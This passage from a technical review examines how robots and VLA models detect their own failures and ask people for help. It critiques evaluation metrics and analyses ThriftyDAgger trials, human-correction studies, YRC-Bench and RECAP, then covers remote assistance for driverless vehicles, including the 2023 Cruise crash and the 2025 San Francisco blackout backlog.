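SAFECAST improves on SAFE in every column. With π0 on the arm, however, an alarm in every run beats all the detectors, and it does so at each threshold tested. F1 rewards constant alarms when failures are common. If a share π of the runs fails, an alarm in every run has a precision of π and perfect recall, so

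F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

The value of 0.732 implies that about 58 percent of the test runs failed. A supervisor could not use such an alarm, but F1 does not count runs that an alarm correctly leaves alone.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also report an area under the ROC curve, which rises from 0.263 to 0.381 for π0 on the arm. The area covers only the part of the curve that the tested thresholds reach, so a value below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean worse than guessing. A larger area can also come from either better separation or thresholds that allow more false alarms. SAFECAST had more data too, with 76 training runs for π0 on the arm versus 44 for SAFE, so some of its gain may come from the extra runs rather than from the changes in them.

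In simulation, adding every kind of visual and verbal change generally worked worse than adding only extra objects and reworded instructions. The advantage of combining visual and verbal changes depends on the measure. For π0, the combination had the best F1 but the smallest area under the curve.

### Models that agree and actions that vary

Many of these failures occur because the members of an ensemble usually learn from the same demonstrations. Keller and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the members often compute similar functions. When they do, their agreement shows only that the same data led them to the same answer.

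The cup simulation is one direct example, since three networks agreed on a goal the teacher had abandoned. Another possible case comes from Keller and colleagues, who negated the instruction mid-run with the words "do not". A score computed from the instruction alone detected the change perfectly, but the disagreement between the two policies reached an AUC of only 0.63. Both policies may have learned to ignore the negation. A cleaner test, which none of these experiments ran, would train one ensemble on shared demonstrations and another on separate sets, then compare how each reacts to the same change.

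The opposite mistake is to treat varied actions as a sign that the robot hasn't learned what to do. Many recent VLA models generate actions from random noise, so the same image can produce different movements. If the teachers sometimes passed an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, as in the earlier example, the model's actions can vary widely even though it has learned to handle the situation well.

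For an action a, an observation x and possible model weights θ, the total variance splits into two parts:

Var(a | x) = average over θ of Var(a | x, θ) + variance over θ of E(a | x, θ).

The first term measures how much a fixed model's actions vary. The second measures how much plausible models disagree, which is epistemic uncertainty. Sampling several actions from one model captures only the first term.

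Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this difference on π0.5. For their own score, they make four slightly altered copies of the model by adding small random changes to its weights:

W′ = W + (σ/√n)ABᵀ,

where A and B are narrow matrices of random numbers, n is the number of inputs to the layer, and σ sets the strength of the change. All the copies and the original start from the same noise, and the variance of their actions is the score. In the comparison method, the weights stay the same and the starting noise varies.

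The tests used LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO that moves the objects, changes their appearance or alters the surroundings. It has 12 groups of tasks, with 500 runs each. In one run, the arm picked up a bowl correctly but set it down where the plate had been in training, and the weight-change score crossed its threshold before the failure. Lee and Har then tested the scores on a physical arm that had learned to pick up a green cup and had to pick up a black one.

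| Score | What it measures | AUC, simulation | Balanced accuracy, simulation | AUC, black cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed weights | Disagreement between altered copies | 0.866 | 0.760 | 0.862 |
| Sampled actions | Variance of actions from one model | 0.814 | 0.712 | 0.803 |
| ACE | Spread of sampled gripper positions | 0.843 | 0.706 | 0.716 |
| RND | Unfamiliarity of the hidden state | 0.736 | 0.630 | 0.948 |
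| PCA-KMeans | Distance to familiar hidden states | 0.625 | 0.568 | 0.822 |

Changed weights had a higher AUC than sampled actions in all 12 groups, which supports the idea that action variety is the poorer warning. But ACE also uses sampled actions, and it had a higher AUC than changed weights in six of the groups, so how a score summarizes the samples seems to matter as well as the source of the variation. Sampled actions also had higher balanced accuracy than changed weights in four groups and gave earlier alarms on average. On the physical arm, RND did better than all the other scores, perhaps because an unfamiliar image is a good predictor of failure in a single task with one changed object.

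Randomly changing the model's weights is also an imperfect way to measure what the robot doesn't know. The score partly measures how sensitive the model is to weight changes, because the changed models are not samples of models that fit the training data equally well. Using one fixed noise value reduces action variety but doesn't eliminate it, because a small weight change could still switch the robot from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right. That would raise the score even though both routes are good.

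The best strength of the changes varied from 0.05 to 0.6 across models and robots. On the physical arm, Lee and Har chose the strength using 20 successful and 10 failed runs with the green cup. The AUC on these runs was 0.75 at a strength of 0.1, but 0.40 at 0.3. The method needs no training, but without failed runs a user would have little basis for choosing the strength.

Keller and colleagues show why action variety can still look like a good measure of ignorance. In one experiment, three of ten tasks initially had demonstrations and seven had none. ACE was fairly good at ranking the tasks by how little data they had, with a correlation of 0.64. After ten rounds of collecting demonstrations, every task had some, and ACE's correlation fell to 0.21. Disagreement between two trained policies still reached a correlation of 0.82. A test that only compares known tasks with new ones would not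 have shown this difference.

### Changes nobody thought to provoke

A provoked test applies only to the changes on the researchers' list. For each kind of change i, let qᵢ be how often it occurs in use, hᵢ the chance that it makes the robot fail, and mᵢ the chance that the robot gives no useful warning before such a failure. The share of runs with a missed request is then

Σᵢ qᵢhᵢmᵢ,

if at most one change occurs in each run. Provoked tests can estimate h and m for the kinds on the list. They don't reveal how often each kind occurs, and for kinds that are not on the list all three numbers remain unknown.

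Suppose that in 1,000 runs, 20 would fail because of a change on the test's list, and the alarm misses 10 percent of those failures. Another 10 would fail because of changes nobody tested, and the alarm misses 80 percent of those. The miss rate measured in the test is 10 percent, but the alarm misses 10 of all 30 failures, or 33 percent. Eight of those 10 misses come from untested changes.

An average over provoked changes also depends on which changes are included. Keller and colleagues' action-layer score has an average AUC of 0.86 over 17 changes. The average is 0.99 for the five changes to the instruction's wording alone and 0.76 for the three changes to the position or orientation of objects. Including more reworded instructions would raise the overall average, and including more moved objects would lower it, even if the robot and the way the score is computed stayed the same.

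Researchers can partly address this by building a detector with some kinds of change and testing it on others, as Vanc and colleagues did with hands and cables. This is a stricter test than using new examples of a familiar fault. But someone still had to think of hands and cables, and both are easy to see. If a gripper slowly loses its hold or a camera drifts by a millimeter a week, there may never be a clear point at which conditions become unfamiliar. The drifting goal in Zhao and colleagues' simulation was a mild version of this problem, and the robot could learn what had changed from the teacher's corrections.

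## Live trials with a person answering the requests

An alarm tested on a recording counts as correct if it sounds before the failure, but in a live trial a person also has to respond to it. The person may arrive too late, misread the situation or make the wrong correction, and the robot may fail again once it has control back. How often a justified request still ends in failure cannot be measured from recordings.

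### Measuring what help achieves

Unaided success is the share of runs the robot completes when nobody can help. Aided success is the share it completes when it can ask for help and a person answers. Three other measures track the time and effort that help takes: the number of requests per run, how long the person spends in control (in actions or seconds), and the switching delay. The switching delay is the time from a request until the person's first useful action, plus the time needed to hand control back.

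The plain difference between the two success rates favors weak robots, which have more failures to rescue. A fairer measure is

rescued share = (aided success − success alone) / (1 − success alone).

The rescued share is the proportion of would-be failures that help turns into successes, provided that help never spoils a run the robot would have completed alone. If help sometimes does, the formula underestimates this share. The two rates in the formula must come from the same policy and the same mix of starting situations. A robot that hands every task to a competent person at the first step has a rescued share of 100 percent, so the measure means little without the number and length of the takeovers.

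### ThriftyDAgger with one robot

In their 2021 trials of ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues measured all of these quantities except the switching delay, so the trials are a useful model despite their age. In the ring-threading task, they trained a policy with each method for 10,000 steps, then ran each policy 100 times alone and 20 times with a supervisor at the keyboard. Applying the formula above to their counts gives the rescued shares below, which they don't report.

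| Method | Success alone | Aided success | Rescued share | Takeovers per aided run | Human actions per aided run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24/100 | 17/20 | 80% | 4.05 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | 48/100 | 11/20 | 13% | 1.50 | 14.5 |
| HG-DAgger (human-gated) | 57/100 | 20/20 | 100% | 1.15 | 17.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49/100 | 12/20 | 22% | 0.60 | 7.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49/100 | 18/20 | 80% | 1.50 | 11.9 |
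| ThriftyDAgger | 73/100 | 20/20 | 100% | 1.35 | 21.3 |

For SafeDAgger, the calculation is (0.85 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24), or 80 percent. For LazyDAgger, it is (0.55 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or 13 percent. LazyDAgger had the better policy but gained far less from having a person available.

Twenty aided runs are too few for a precise figure. One more success would raise LazyDAgger's rescued share from 13 to 23 percent, and chance could explain the entire gap between its success rates with and without help. The true rescued share would also be 23 percent if help had caused a tenth of the runs that LazyDAgger would otherwise have completed to fail. ThriftyDAgger's 20 successes in 20 runs don't establish that it never fails with help.

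Judging from the number of takeovers, LazyDAgger's result was probably not due to missed requests. Hoque and colleagues give the average number of takeovers in successful runs and the total over all runs, so subtraction gives the number in failed runs. LazyDAgger's nine failed runs together contained about 11 takeovers and 150 human actions. The eight failed runs of ThriftyDAgger without novelty contained about eight takeovers. Some failed runs may have had none, but in many of them a person took over and the robot failed anyway. Either the requests came too late, or the robot got control back too early. A test on recordings could have counted these requests as correct detections.

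Removing the novelty score from ThriftyDAgger's ask rule cut aided success from 20 to 12 runs in 20, a large drop even for a small sample. Removing the risk score cut it only to 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both reduced versions did much worse than the full method when the robot worked alone.

The methods compared in that last result did not learn from equal amounts of data. Beyond the shared demonstrations, ThriftyDAgger's supervisor supplied 4,153 actions during training, compared with 1,705 for HG-DAgger, 996 for LazyDAgger and 936 for ThriftyDAgger without risk. The risk condition keeps the person in control for longer. Takeovers in successful training runs averaged about 50 actions with it and about 8 without it. Some of ThriftyDAgger's lead probably comes from this extra data. Hoque and colleagues conclude that ThriftyDAgger's requests are as informative as interventions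 whose timing a human expert chooses, but the experiment does not compare equal numbers of corrections. The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, though, since the version without novelty had more human data than HG-DAgger and still did worse alone.

ThriftyDAgger also succeeded less often with human help during training, in 76 of 86 runs compared with all 83 for HG-DAgger. In a harder block-stacking task, ThriftyDAgger no longer outperformed HG-DAgger when the robot worked alone, succeeding in 52 of 100 runs compared with HG-DAgger's 56.

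### Cable routing on a physical robot

Hoque and colleagues then used a surgical robot to lay a red cable in a figure eight around four pegs. The policy's only input was a 64-by-64-pixel camera image. The policy learned from 25 demonstrations and 1,500 steps of interactive training. A policy trained only on the demonstrations failed in all 15 test runs.

| Method | Success alone | Aided success | Takeovers in 15 aided runs | Human actions in 15 aided runs |
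|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10/15 | 15/15 | 6 | 41 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 12/15 | 15/15 | 6 | 23 |

ThriftyDAgger asked for help six times in the 15 aided runs. At its unaided success rate, it would have failed in about three of them. This is a good result for a robot working from images, and the supervisor had little to do. But the setup limited the effect of mistakes. No action moved the gripper by more than a centimeter, and the software kept it out of a circle around each peg, so it could not hit one. Hoque and colleagues did not test SafeDAgger or LazyDAgger on this task, and 15 runs are too few to conclude much from the difference between 10 and 12 successes.

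### Three robots and a card game

These methods are meant for a supervisor who has several robots or other work to attend to. Hoque and colleagues therefore asked ten people, some with no experience of robotics, to supervise three simulated robots that threaded rings at the same time. Between requests, the participants played a memory game, matching pairs of face-down cards. A chime signaled them to leave the game and switch to the robot's screen. If several robots needed help, the software queued their requests in order of arrival.

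Each participant used all four methods in random order, for 350 timesteps per method. With HG-DAgger, the participant watched all three robots and chose when to step in, instead of playing a game.

| Method | Tasks completed | Takeovers | Human actions | Card pairs found | Mean robot idle time (steps) | Time spent operating a robot (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198 | – | – | 533 |
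| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 | 38.4 | 448 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 | 37.1 | 415 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 | 25.8 | 365 |

ThriftyDAgger's robots completed 80 percent more tasks than those of the next best method, and participants found 58 percent more card pairs than with LazyDAgger. Participants also reported less mental demand and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger. SafeDAgger frustrated them because it kept interrupting their game, often for situations that looked much like the last one. HG-DAgger was tiring because they had to follow three robots at once. Researchers often judge an ask rule against a person who chooses when to intervene, but this study suggests that such a person is a poor standard when they have several robots to watch.

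The number of robots matters because their requests overlap. With ThriftyDAgger, participants were operating a robot for 179 of the 350 steps, or about 60 steps per robot. At that rate, six robots would need more than all of one person's time, even if switching between robots took no time. Robots would spend much of their time waiting well before there were six of them. If the person answers requests in order of arrival, an urgent request from a robot with a slipping cup may also wait behind one from a robot that is merely lost.

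The experiment does not show how long people took to switch. If the simulator froze between key presses, as it did in the single-robot version of the task, the idle times come mainly from queueing, not slow reactions.

The ranking of the methods can depend on the missing number. If L is now the delay of a switch to the person and back, the earlier formula for a supervisor's burden gives, for successful training runs with one robot,

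ThriftyDAgger: 0.88L + 43.6

LazyDAgger: 1.46L + 13.2.

ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden only if L exceeds about 52 actions. In the three-robot study, an action took a participant about two seconds, so switching to the robot and back would have to take well over a minute and a half. That is plausible for someone who has to walk across a warehouse, but less so for someone who only changes screens. The comparison with SafeDAgger depends much less on L, because SafeDAgger, with 3.89 takeovers and 19.8 actions per run, is the heavier burden once L exceeds about eight actions.

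### Trials from 2025 and 2026

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* reports trials in which a robot could either ask a person a question in words or ask them to take over. The software sampled ten possible action sequences from the policy and used a learned simulator to predict the camera images that would follow each. One Gemini model described the predicted outcomes in words. Another assigned probabilities to the descriptions and to "none of the above", and conformal prediction turned these probabilities into a set of plausible options. As in KnowNo, the robot acted if the set contained a single action and asked a question if it contained several options. If only "none of the above" remained, it requested a takeover.

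A physical robot arm put a cup into one of two bins or inserted a table leg into one of two holes. Each method had 40 trials per task, half with ambiguous instructions. The table gives the average share of a run's steps that required a person.

| Task | Questions and takeovers | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Table leg into hole | 5% | 6% | 26% |
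| Nut onto peg, simulated | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

EnsembleDAgger asked for more help because it reacts to variation in the actions, and there were several good ways to do each task. The comparison with HG-DAgger is harder to interpret because the figures understate how much of the person's time each method used. They count each question from the new method as one step, however long the person took to read and answer it, and they leave out the time the person spent watching the robot under HG-DAgger.

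The Gemini model also made a confident error in the trials. Suppose the instruction is to use the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand, and all ten action sequences lead to the right-hand hole. When asked directly, the model strongly favored that hole and did not account for the possibility that the user was left-handed. The remedy was to have the model first list what the user might mean and then judge the actions under each meaning. In the cup task, choosing actions with an uncalibrated model raised the success rate by 45 percentage points when instructions were clear, but by only 15 when they were ambiguous. Calibration and questions added another 15 points in the ambiguous cases, or three runs in 20.

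In *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), people helped a robot arm by guiding its movements with a joystick. Seventeen novices used the arm to tidy a table in five subtasks, such as opening a drawer and putting a pen in a cup. They gave spoken instructions to π0.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) model. When the arm was about to grasp or release something, the software notified the participant on the screen and through the joystick, and the participant guided the movement. The software combined the joystick command with the model's prediction so that a simple joystick could steer an arm with many joints.

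| Method | Subtasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken instructions only | 13.7% | Over the 7-minute limit |
| Spoken instructions and joystick help | 91.3% | 324.5 s |
| Joystick only | 96.3% | 305.9 s |

For subtasks, the rescue formula gives (0.913 − 0.137) / (1 − 0.137), or about 90 percent. This figure does not measure how well the robot asks, because participants also stepped in uninvited. In one run, the model stayed fixed on a drawer it had just opened when it should have fetched a grape, and the participant steered the arm away. The request depends on a camera-based detector of imminent contact and on whether the model is about to move the gripper, not on uncertainty, so the robot asks before easy grasps as well as hard ones.

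The joystick-only condition, which many trials lack, is valuable because it shows whether the robot's participation helps at all. Here the robot's participation did not improve speed or success, but it did reduce effort. Participants used the joystick for 42 percent of the time and their voice for another 15 percent, and they reported less mental and physical strain, but they trusted the shared system less than direct control. Song and colleagues built the system for people with motor impairments, but all the participants were able-bodied.

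A spoken or written answer is easier for a person to give, but the robot still has to act on it. In *CollabVLA*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA model to describe its situation, decide whether to ask, and use a short hint to choose its next actions. In simulation, they compared it with an otherwise identical version that could not ask.

| Simulated task | Success without asking | Success with asking | Rescued share |
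|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up an item | 50.8% | 58.5% | 16% |
| Opening or closing a drawer | 55.5% | 63.8% | 19% |

The rescued shares, again calculated from the published success rates, are low even though the helper was a language model with access to each task's hidden goal. A hint can help the robot choose which of two cans to pick up, but it cannot correct a clumsy grasp.

Sun and colleagues also ran small trials on two physical robot arms, with a person providing hints. They gave two older models, π0 and OpenVLA, the same ability to ask and tested them alongside CollabVLA on five kinds of task, each with four levels of difficulty. CollabVLA completed an average of 2.5 of the four levels, the π0 version 2.3, and the OpenVLA version 0.9. In the examples they present, OpenVLA asked too often, while π0 asked but had trouble turning the answer into useful movement. A test that scores only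 the timing of requests would reveal neither problem. The trials didn't include runs without asking, so they don't show how many failures the hints prevented.

### Delay, attention and wrong corrections

A slow response can make a justified request useless, and it can also damage what the robot learns. Hoque and colleagues paused their simulator partly so that it would not record the supervisor's inaction as correct behavior. A robot that learns in real time does not get this pause. If a person spends the first two seconds of a takeover working out what is wrong, the software may store two seconds of "do nothing" as the right response to danger. Designers can discard the start of each takeover, but then they also discard the reaction of anyone who responded at once.

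Supervisors may become less attentive as the robot improves, because a robot that seldom asks for help gives them little practice and little reason to stay alert. None of the trials described here tested this. In the three-robot study with ThriftyDAgger, a request came about every 80 seconds and participants were told to respond to the chime immediately, so they had no chance to become bored or forget the controls. A direct test would keep the robot's errors the same, vary the time between requests from minutes to hours, and record how quickly and how well people respond.

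Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about wrong corrections in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. They asked 60 people at Yale to supervise a robot arm that placed colored shapes in matching holes. The robot never asked for help, so participants decided for themselves when to push the arm toward the right hole. They believed that the robot was learning from them and that their pay depended on its success, but it was following a fixed program.

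Without correction, the robot would have succeeded in 75 percent of its 64 trials for half of the participants and in 25 percent for the other half. Its movements also varied in legibility, meaning how early an observer can tell where the arm is going. Some participants saw short, efficient movements, others saw movements exaggerated to reveal the goal, and others saw movements that at first pointed toward the wrong goal.

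| | Good robot (75% success) | Poor robot (25% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that participants did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that participants corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |

Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite, with people trusting a good robot too much and a poor one too little. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Participants who supervised the poor robot did intervene later. When movements were efficient or exaggerated, they made their first correction with about 4 percent of the path left, compared with about 15 percent for the good robot. Fatigue from correcting the robot often is a less likely cause of the missed corrections, because participants missed more in the first half of the experiment than in the second.

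Legibility had no clear effect on whether people made the right decision. The experiment had only ten participants for each combination of robot and movement style, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. When they analyzed timing, Wang and colleagues treated every correction as independent even though many came from the same person, so those results look more certain than they are.

Some learning methods treat the absence of a correction as approval. Wang and colleagues advise designers to rely less on this when the robot is good, because they found that 7.1 percent of the good robot's uncorrected trials were failures, compared with 4.1 percent of the poor robot's. These figures do not fit their other results. The poor robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 trials, and participants left about 5.4 of those uncorrected, along with 15.7 successes, so about 26 percent of its uncorrected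 trials were failures. The same calculation for the good robot gives about 1 percent. Averaging person by person could lower the 26 percent figure, but not below about 8 percent. The absence of a correction was therefore much weaker evidence of success when the robot was poor.

The trials also don't show whether people remain watchful over reliable robots, because even the good robot was heading for failure in one trial in four, and each participant supervised only 64 trials. Someone who sees one failure a month may behave quite differently.

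### Answers from a simulated teacher

Live trials are slow, so many researchers replace the person with software. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) introduced YRC-Bench, a benchmark for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert and when to take it back. It covers 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. They tested more than 2,600 decision rules, which would have been impractical with human experts.

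The agent has mastered its training tasks and then faces unfamiliar ones in the test. It has no access to the expert until then, so its designers have to choose the threshold for asking for help without seeing the expert give any. Danesh and colleagues therefore train a weaker copy of the agent. On the training tasks, the weak copy acts as the learner and the normal agent acts as the expert, and the designers select the threshold that works best for this pair.

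In the final test, each step under the expert's control has a cost:

score per step = reward − α · R̄,

where R̄ is roughly the expert's average reward per step and α, between 0 and 1, sets the price of help. When the agent acts alone, it keeps the full reward. With α = 1, an agent that leaves everything to the expert scores about zero. The benchmark combines the results over several values of α.

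No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a suitably chosen probability at each step, beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. When Danesh and colleagues trained a rule directly on the test tasks with access to the expert, results improved substantially in ten environments. That training makes the comparison with the other methods unfair, but the result shows that better rules exist.

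Random asking also benefits because the benchmark penalizes help by the number of steps under expert control and ignores the number of switches. Suppose an agent calls the expert with a probability of 30 percent at each step of a 100-step run. The expert acts for about 30 steps, but control passes to the expert about 21 times. If each switch there and back takes a person as long as 10 steps, the total burden is about 21 × 10 + 30, or 240 steps' worth of time. One continuous takeover of 30 steps would take only 40. Interruptions do not burden a simulated expert, so the benchmark rates the two patterns about equally if they earn the same reward.

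Other simulated teachers avoid different difficulties that a person would face. The neural network that taught AIM in the driving simulator took over according to a fixed formula. The language model in CollabVLA's simulation received the hidden goal before answering, so it didn't have to infer what the robot was trying to do. Such teachers respond at once, however rare the requests are, so the results don't include the effects of delays or lapses of attention.

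The effect can be large because the conditions for a rescue multiply. The robot has to ask, the person has to arrive in time, the correction has to be right, and the robot has to succeed after it regains control. If each condition holds in 90 percent of the cases in which the earlier ones do, the rescued share is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 66 percent.

If a simulated teacher always answers promptly and correctly, the second and third factors become 1 and the result rises to 81 percent. With a real person, these factors may be lower in the cases that matter most, because a scene that confuses the robot, such as one with a transparent object or a hidden edge, can also confuse a person looking through the same camera.

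Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may not capture human variability and bias. YRC-Bench lets users vary the expert's competence. Designers could also delay each answer, make some corrections wrong, and penalize every switch. If the rescued share falls sharply when the delay rises from one second to five, the method needs an earlier alarm or a safe way to wait. Designers still have to measure people to choose realistic delays and error rates.

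## Requests for help in deployed fleets

Outside the laboratory, the scene keeps changing while a person decides what to do, and many robots may need the same few people at once. Evidence from robots at work is patchier than evidence from trials, because operators choose what to publish and investigators mostly write about cases that went wrong. Some robot arms learn from the corrections they receive at work, but a person usually decides when to correct them. Driverless taxis and trucks decide for themselves when to ask for help, but according to their operators, each answer applies only to the case at hand, and engineers make any wider change by updating the software.

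### Robots that learn on the job

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) introduces Sirius, a system in which a robot arm works under supervision while its policy retrains in the background for use in the next round of work. Sirius is human-gated, meaning that the operator decides when to intervene. Liu and colleagues preferred this to having the robot ask for help because they wanted every task to succeed, and with the operator's help every task did.

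Sirius sorts its training data into four classes: demonstrations, the robot's own actions, interventions, and the 15 robot actions just before each intervention. Those 15 actions take about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time, so they probably include the mistake that made the operator step in. Each example receives the weight

w = P\*(class) / P(class),

where P is the share of the class in the data and P\* the share it should have in training. Liu and colleagues set P\* to one half for interventions and to zero for the actions before them. Demonstrations keep their share, and the robot's other actions fill the rest. Suppose the data are 20 percent demonstrations, 60 percent ordinary robot actions, 10 percent interventions and 10 percent pre-intervention actions. An intervention then counts five times, a demonstration once, an ordinary robot action half, and a pre-intervention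 action not at all.

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on four tasks, including fitting gears and packing coffee pods with a physical arm. Over three rounds, the share of steps under human control fell, and the policy succeeded more often without help. However, each task had only one operator, who had to watch constantly, and the tasks were laboratory versions of factory work.

Later systems used software to do some of the monitoring. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) added a monitor that predicts anomalies. Its experiments involved five operators and slow tasks in which a person can easily correct a mistake by remote control. In *ARMADA* (2025), the robots detect their own failures and share control with people. After two rounds of retraining, ARMADA's intervention rate had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. But ARMADA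 started from a higher rate, so its robots did not necessarily end up needing less help.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has taken learning from corrections closer to commercial work. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, trained a VLA model to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. Their method, RECAP, learns from demonstrations, from corrections and from runs that nobody corrected. A separate network, the value function, looks at the camera images and the instruction and predicts how many steps remain until success. Leaving aside a rescaling of the numbers, the advantage of a stretch of N steps is

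A = (predicted steps left before) − (predicted steps left after) − N.

If the prediction falls from 300 to 200 over 50 steps, the robot has progressed faster than expected and A is +50. If it falls only to 280, A is −30. The policy trains on both good and bad stretches, each labeled by whether A exceeded a threshold for the task. During deployment, the policy runs with the label set to "positive", so it reproduces the better behavior.

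Actions from human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always correct well. They also write that an intervention disrupts the run and even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality, so they use corrections mainly to remove large mistakes.

On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and others assembled boxes for use in a factory. But the robot did not request the corrections, because an expert watched some of the training runs and decided when to step in. Amin and colleagues evaluate the policy by its success rate and successful runs per hour, neither of which measures how often a person intervened.

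The value function could in principle be used to decide when the robot should ask for help, since its predictions worsen noticeably when the robot makes a mistake. RECAP uses it only in training. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts RECAP to humanoid robots for shops and trains them on their own unaided runs, confirms that the robot never uses these predictions while it works. A robot trained this way learns from its mistakes, but nothing in the method makes it stop and ask when it is about to repeat one.

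### Remote assistance for driverless vehicles

Driverless taxis are the best-documented machines that ask people for help in everyday service. When the software is unsure how to proceed, it contacts a remote assistance agent, who sees the scene through the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a route while the software keeps control of the car. At Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, only a special response team in the United States can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

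Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which provided more than 400,000 rides a week. These figures set only a loose upper limit on how often the cars ask for help. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or about one hour for every 34 rides. If a request takes a minute of an agent's time, the staff could answer up to about 1.8 requests per ride, but the actual rate could be anywhere from that to almost zero.

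In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven large American autonomous vehicle operators how often remote staff help their vehicles, and all seven refused to answer, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey). Interiano (2026), replying for the truck company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, said only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility argued in a letter published with Interiano's that such figures change quickly, follow no common standard and could mislead. That is a fair objection to ranking companies against each other, since one might count every session and another only those that changed the vehicle's plan, but it is a poor reason for a company to withhold its own figure and definition.

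The senator also asked how long a vehicle waits after requesting help before a person begins to respond. The published answers mostly give the one-way network delay, which averages 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. These figures leave out the time an agent takes to become free and understand the scene, which is probably most of the wait.

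Aurora's trucks send a request for help when they encounter something like an unusual road closure. If nobody answers, they perform a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Interiano writes that Aurora records the help sessions and reviews them to improve the product. The fleet may therefore eventually learn from the help, but through engineers rather than by retraining on each answer.

Three incidents show different ways in which remote help can fail.

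### Cruise, October 2023: the car did not wait for an answer

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next nine seconds from investigators' reports. The Cruise car hit the woman at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her with a front wheel. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the software had also lost track of the woman's position and was wrong about the car's own position (Fox Business, *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*).

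The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It moved again 0.05 seconds later, too soon for anyone to have answered a question, and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour while pulling out of traffic. It sent remote staff a three-second video of the collision but did not wait for a reply. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

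The car acted directly on a wrong classification, which had the same effect as a confident error. Its own data contained evidence against the classification. A side camera showed the woman's lower legs throughout, and at 3.8 seconds a front wheel began to spin because her body was holding the car back. The software eventually slowed the car because of the wheel slip, without detecting that anyone was underneath. Otherwise, the car might have driven up to 100 feet. A simple check that the wheels were moving the car as intended therefore helped more than the software's model of the scene.

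Koopman argues that if a car has probably just hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her, it should need a person's approval before it moves. NHTSA (2023), the US road-safety regulator, lists a recall of software in 950 Cruise vehicles because the software could wrongly move a car to the roadside after a crash. In a statement in Autonomous Vehicle International, Cruise describes the problem as the car pulling over when it should have stayed still, and announces an update to correct this.

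The order of events was safer in a later collision in Santa Monica. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that a Waymo car hit a student at low speed and stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called emergency services and only later directed the car to the curb.

### San Francisco, December 2025: the answers came late

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's software correctly treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes ask a person to confirm before they cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. So many requests came in that a backlog formed, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

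SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That is half the worldwide fleet Waymo reported two months later, so the figure may count stalls rather than separate cars. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

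Each request may have been sensible on its own, but too many arrived together. Cars normally meet puzzling situations at different times, but a power cut causes the same problem for hundreds of them at once. Suppose 70 agents each answer one request a minute. At 60 requests a minute, there is hardly any queue. At 100 a minute, the queue grows by 30 every minute, so after half an hour 900 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait about 13 minutes. A test that scores runs one at a time cannot detect this failure, however many runs it includes.

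Stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult when remote assistance handles each car separately. A remote agent can answer one car's request correctly while other cars still block it from moving.

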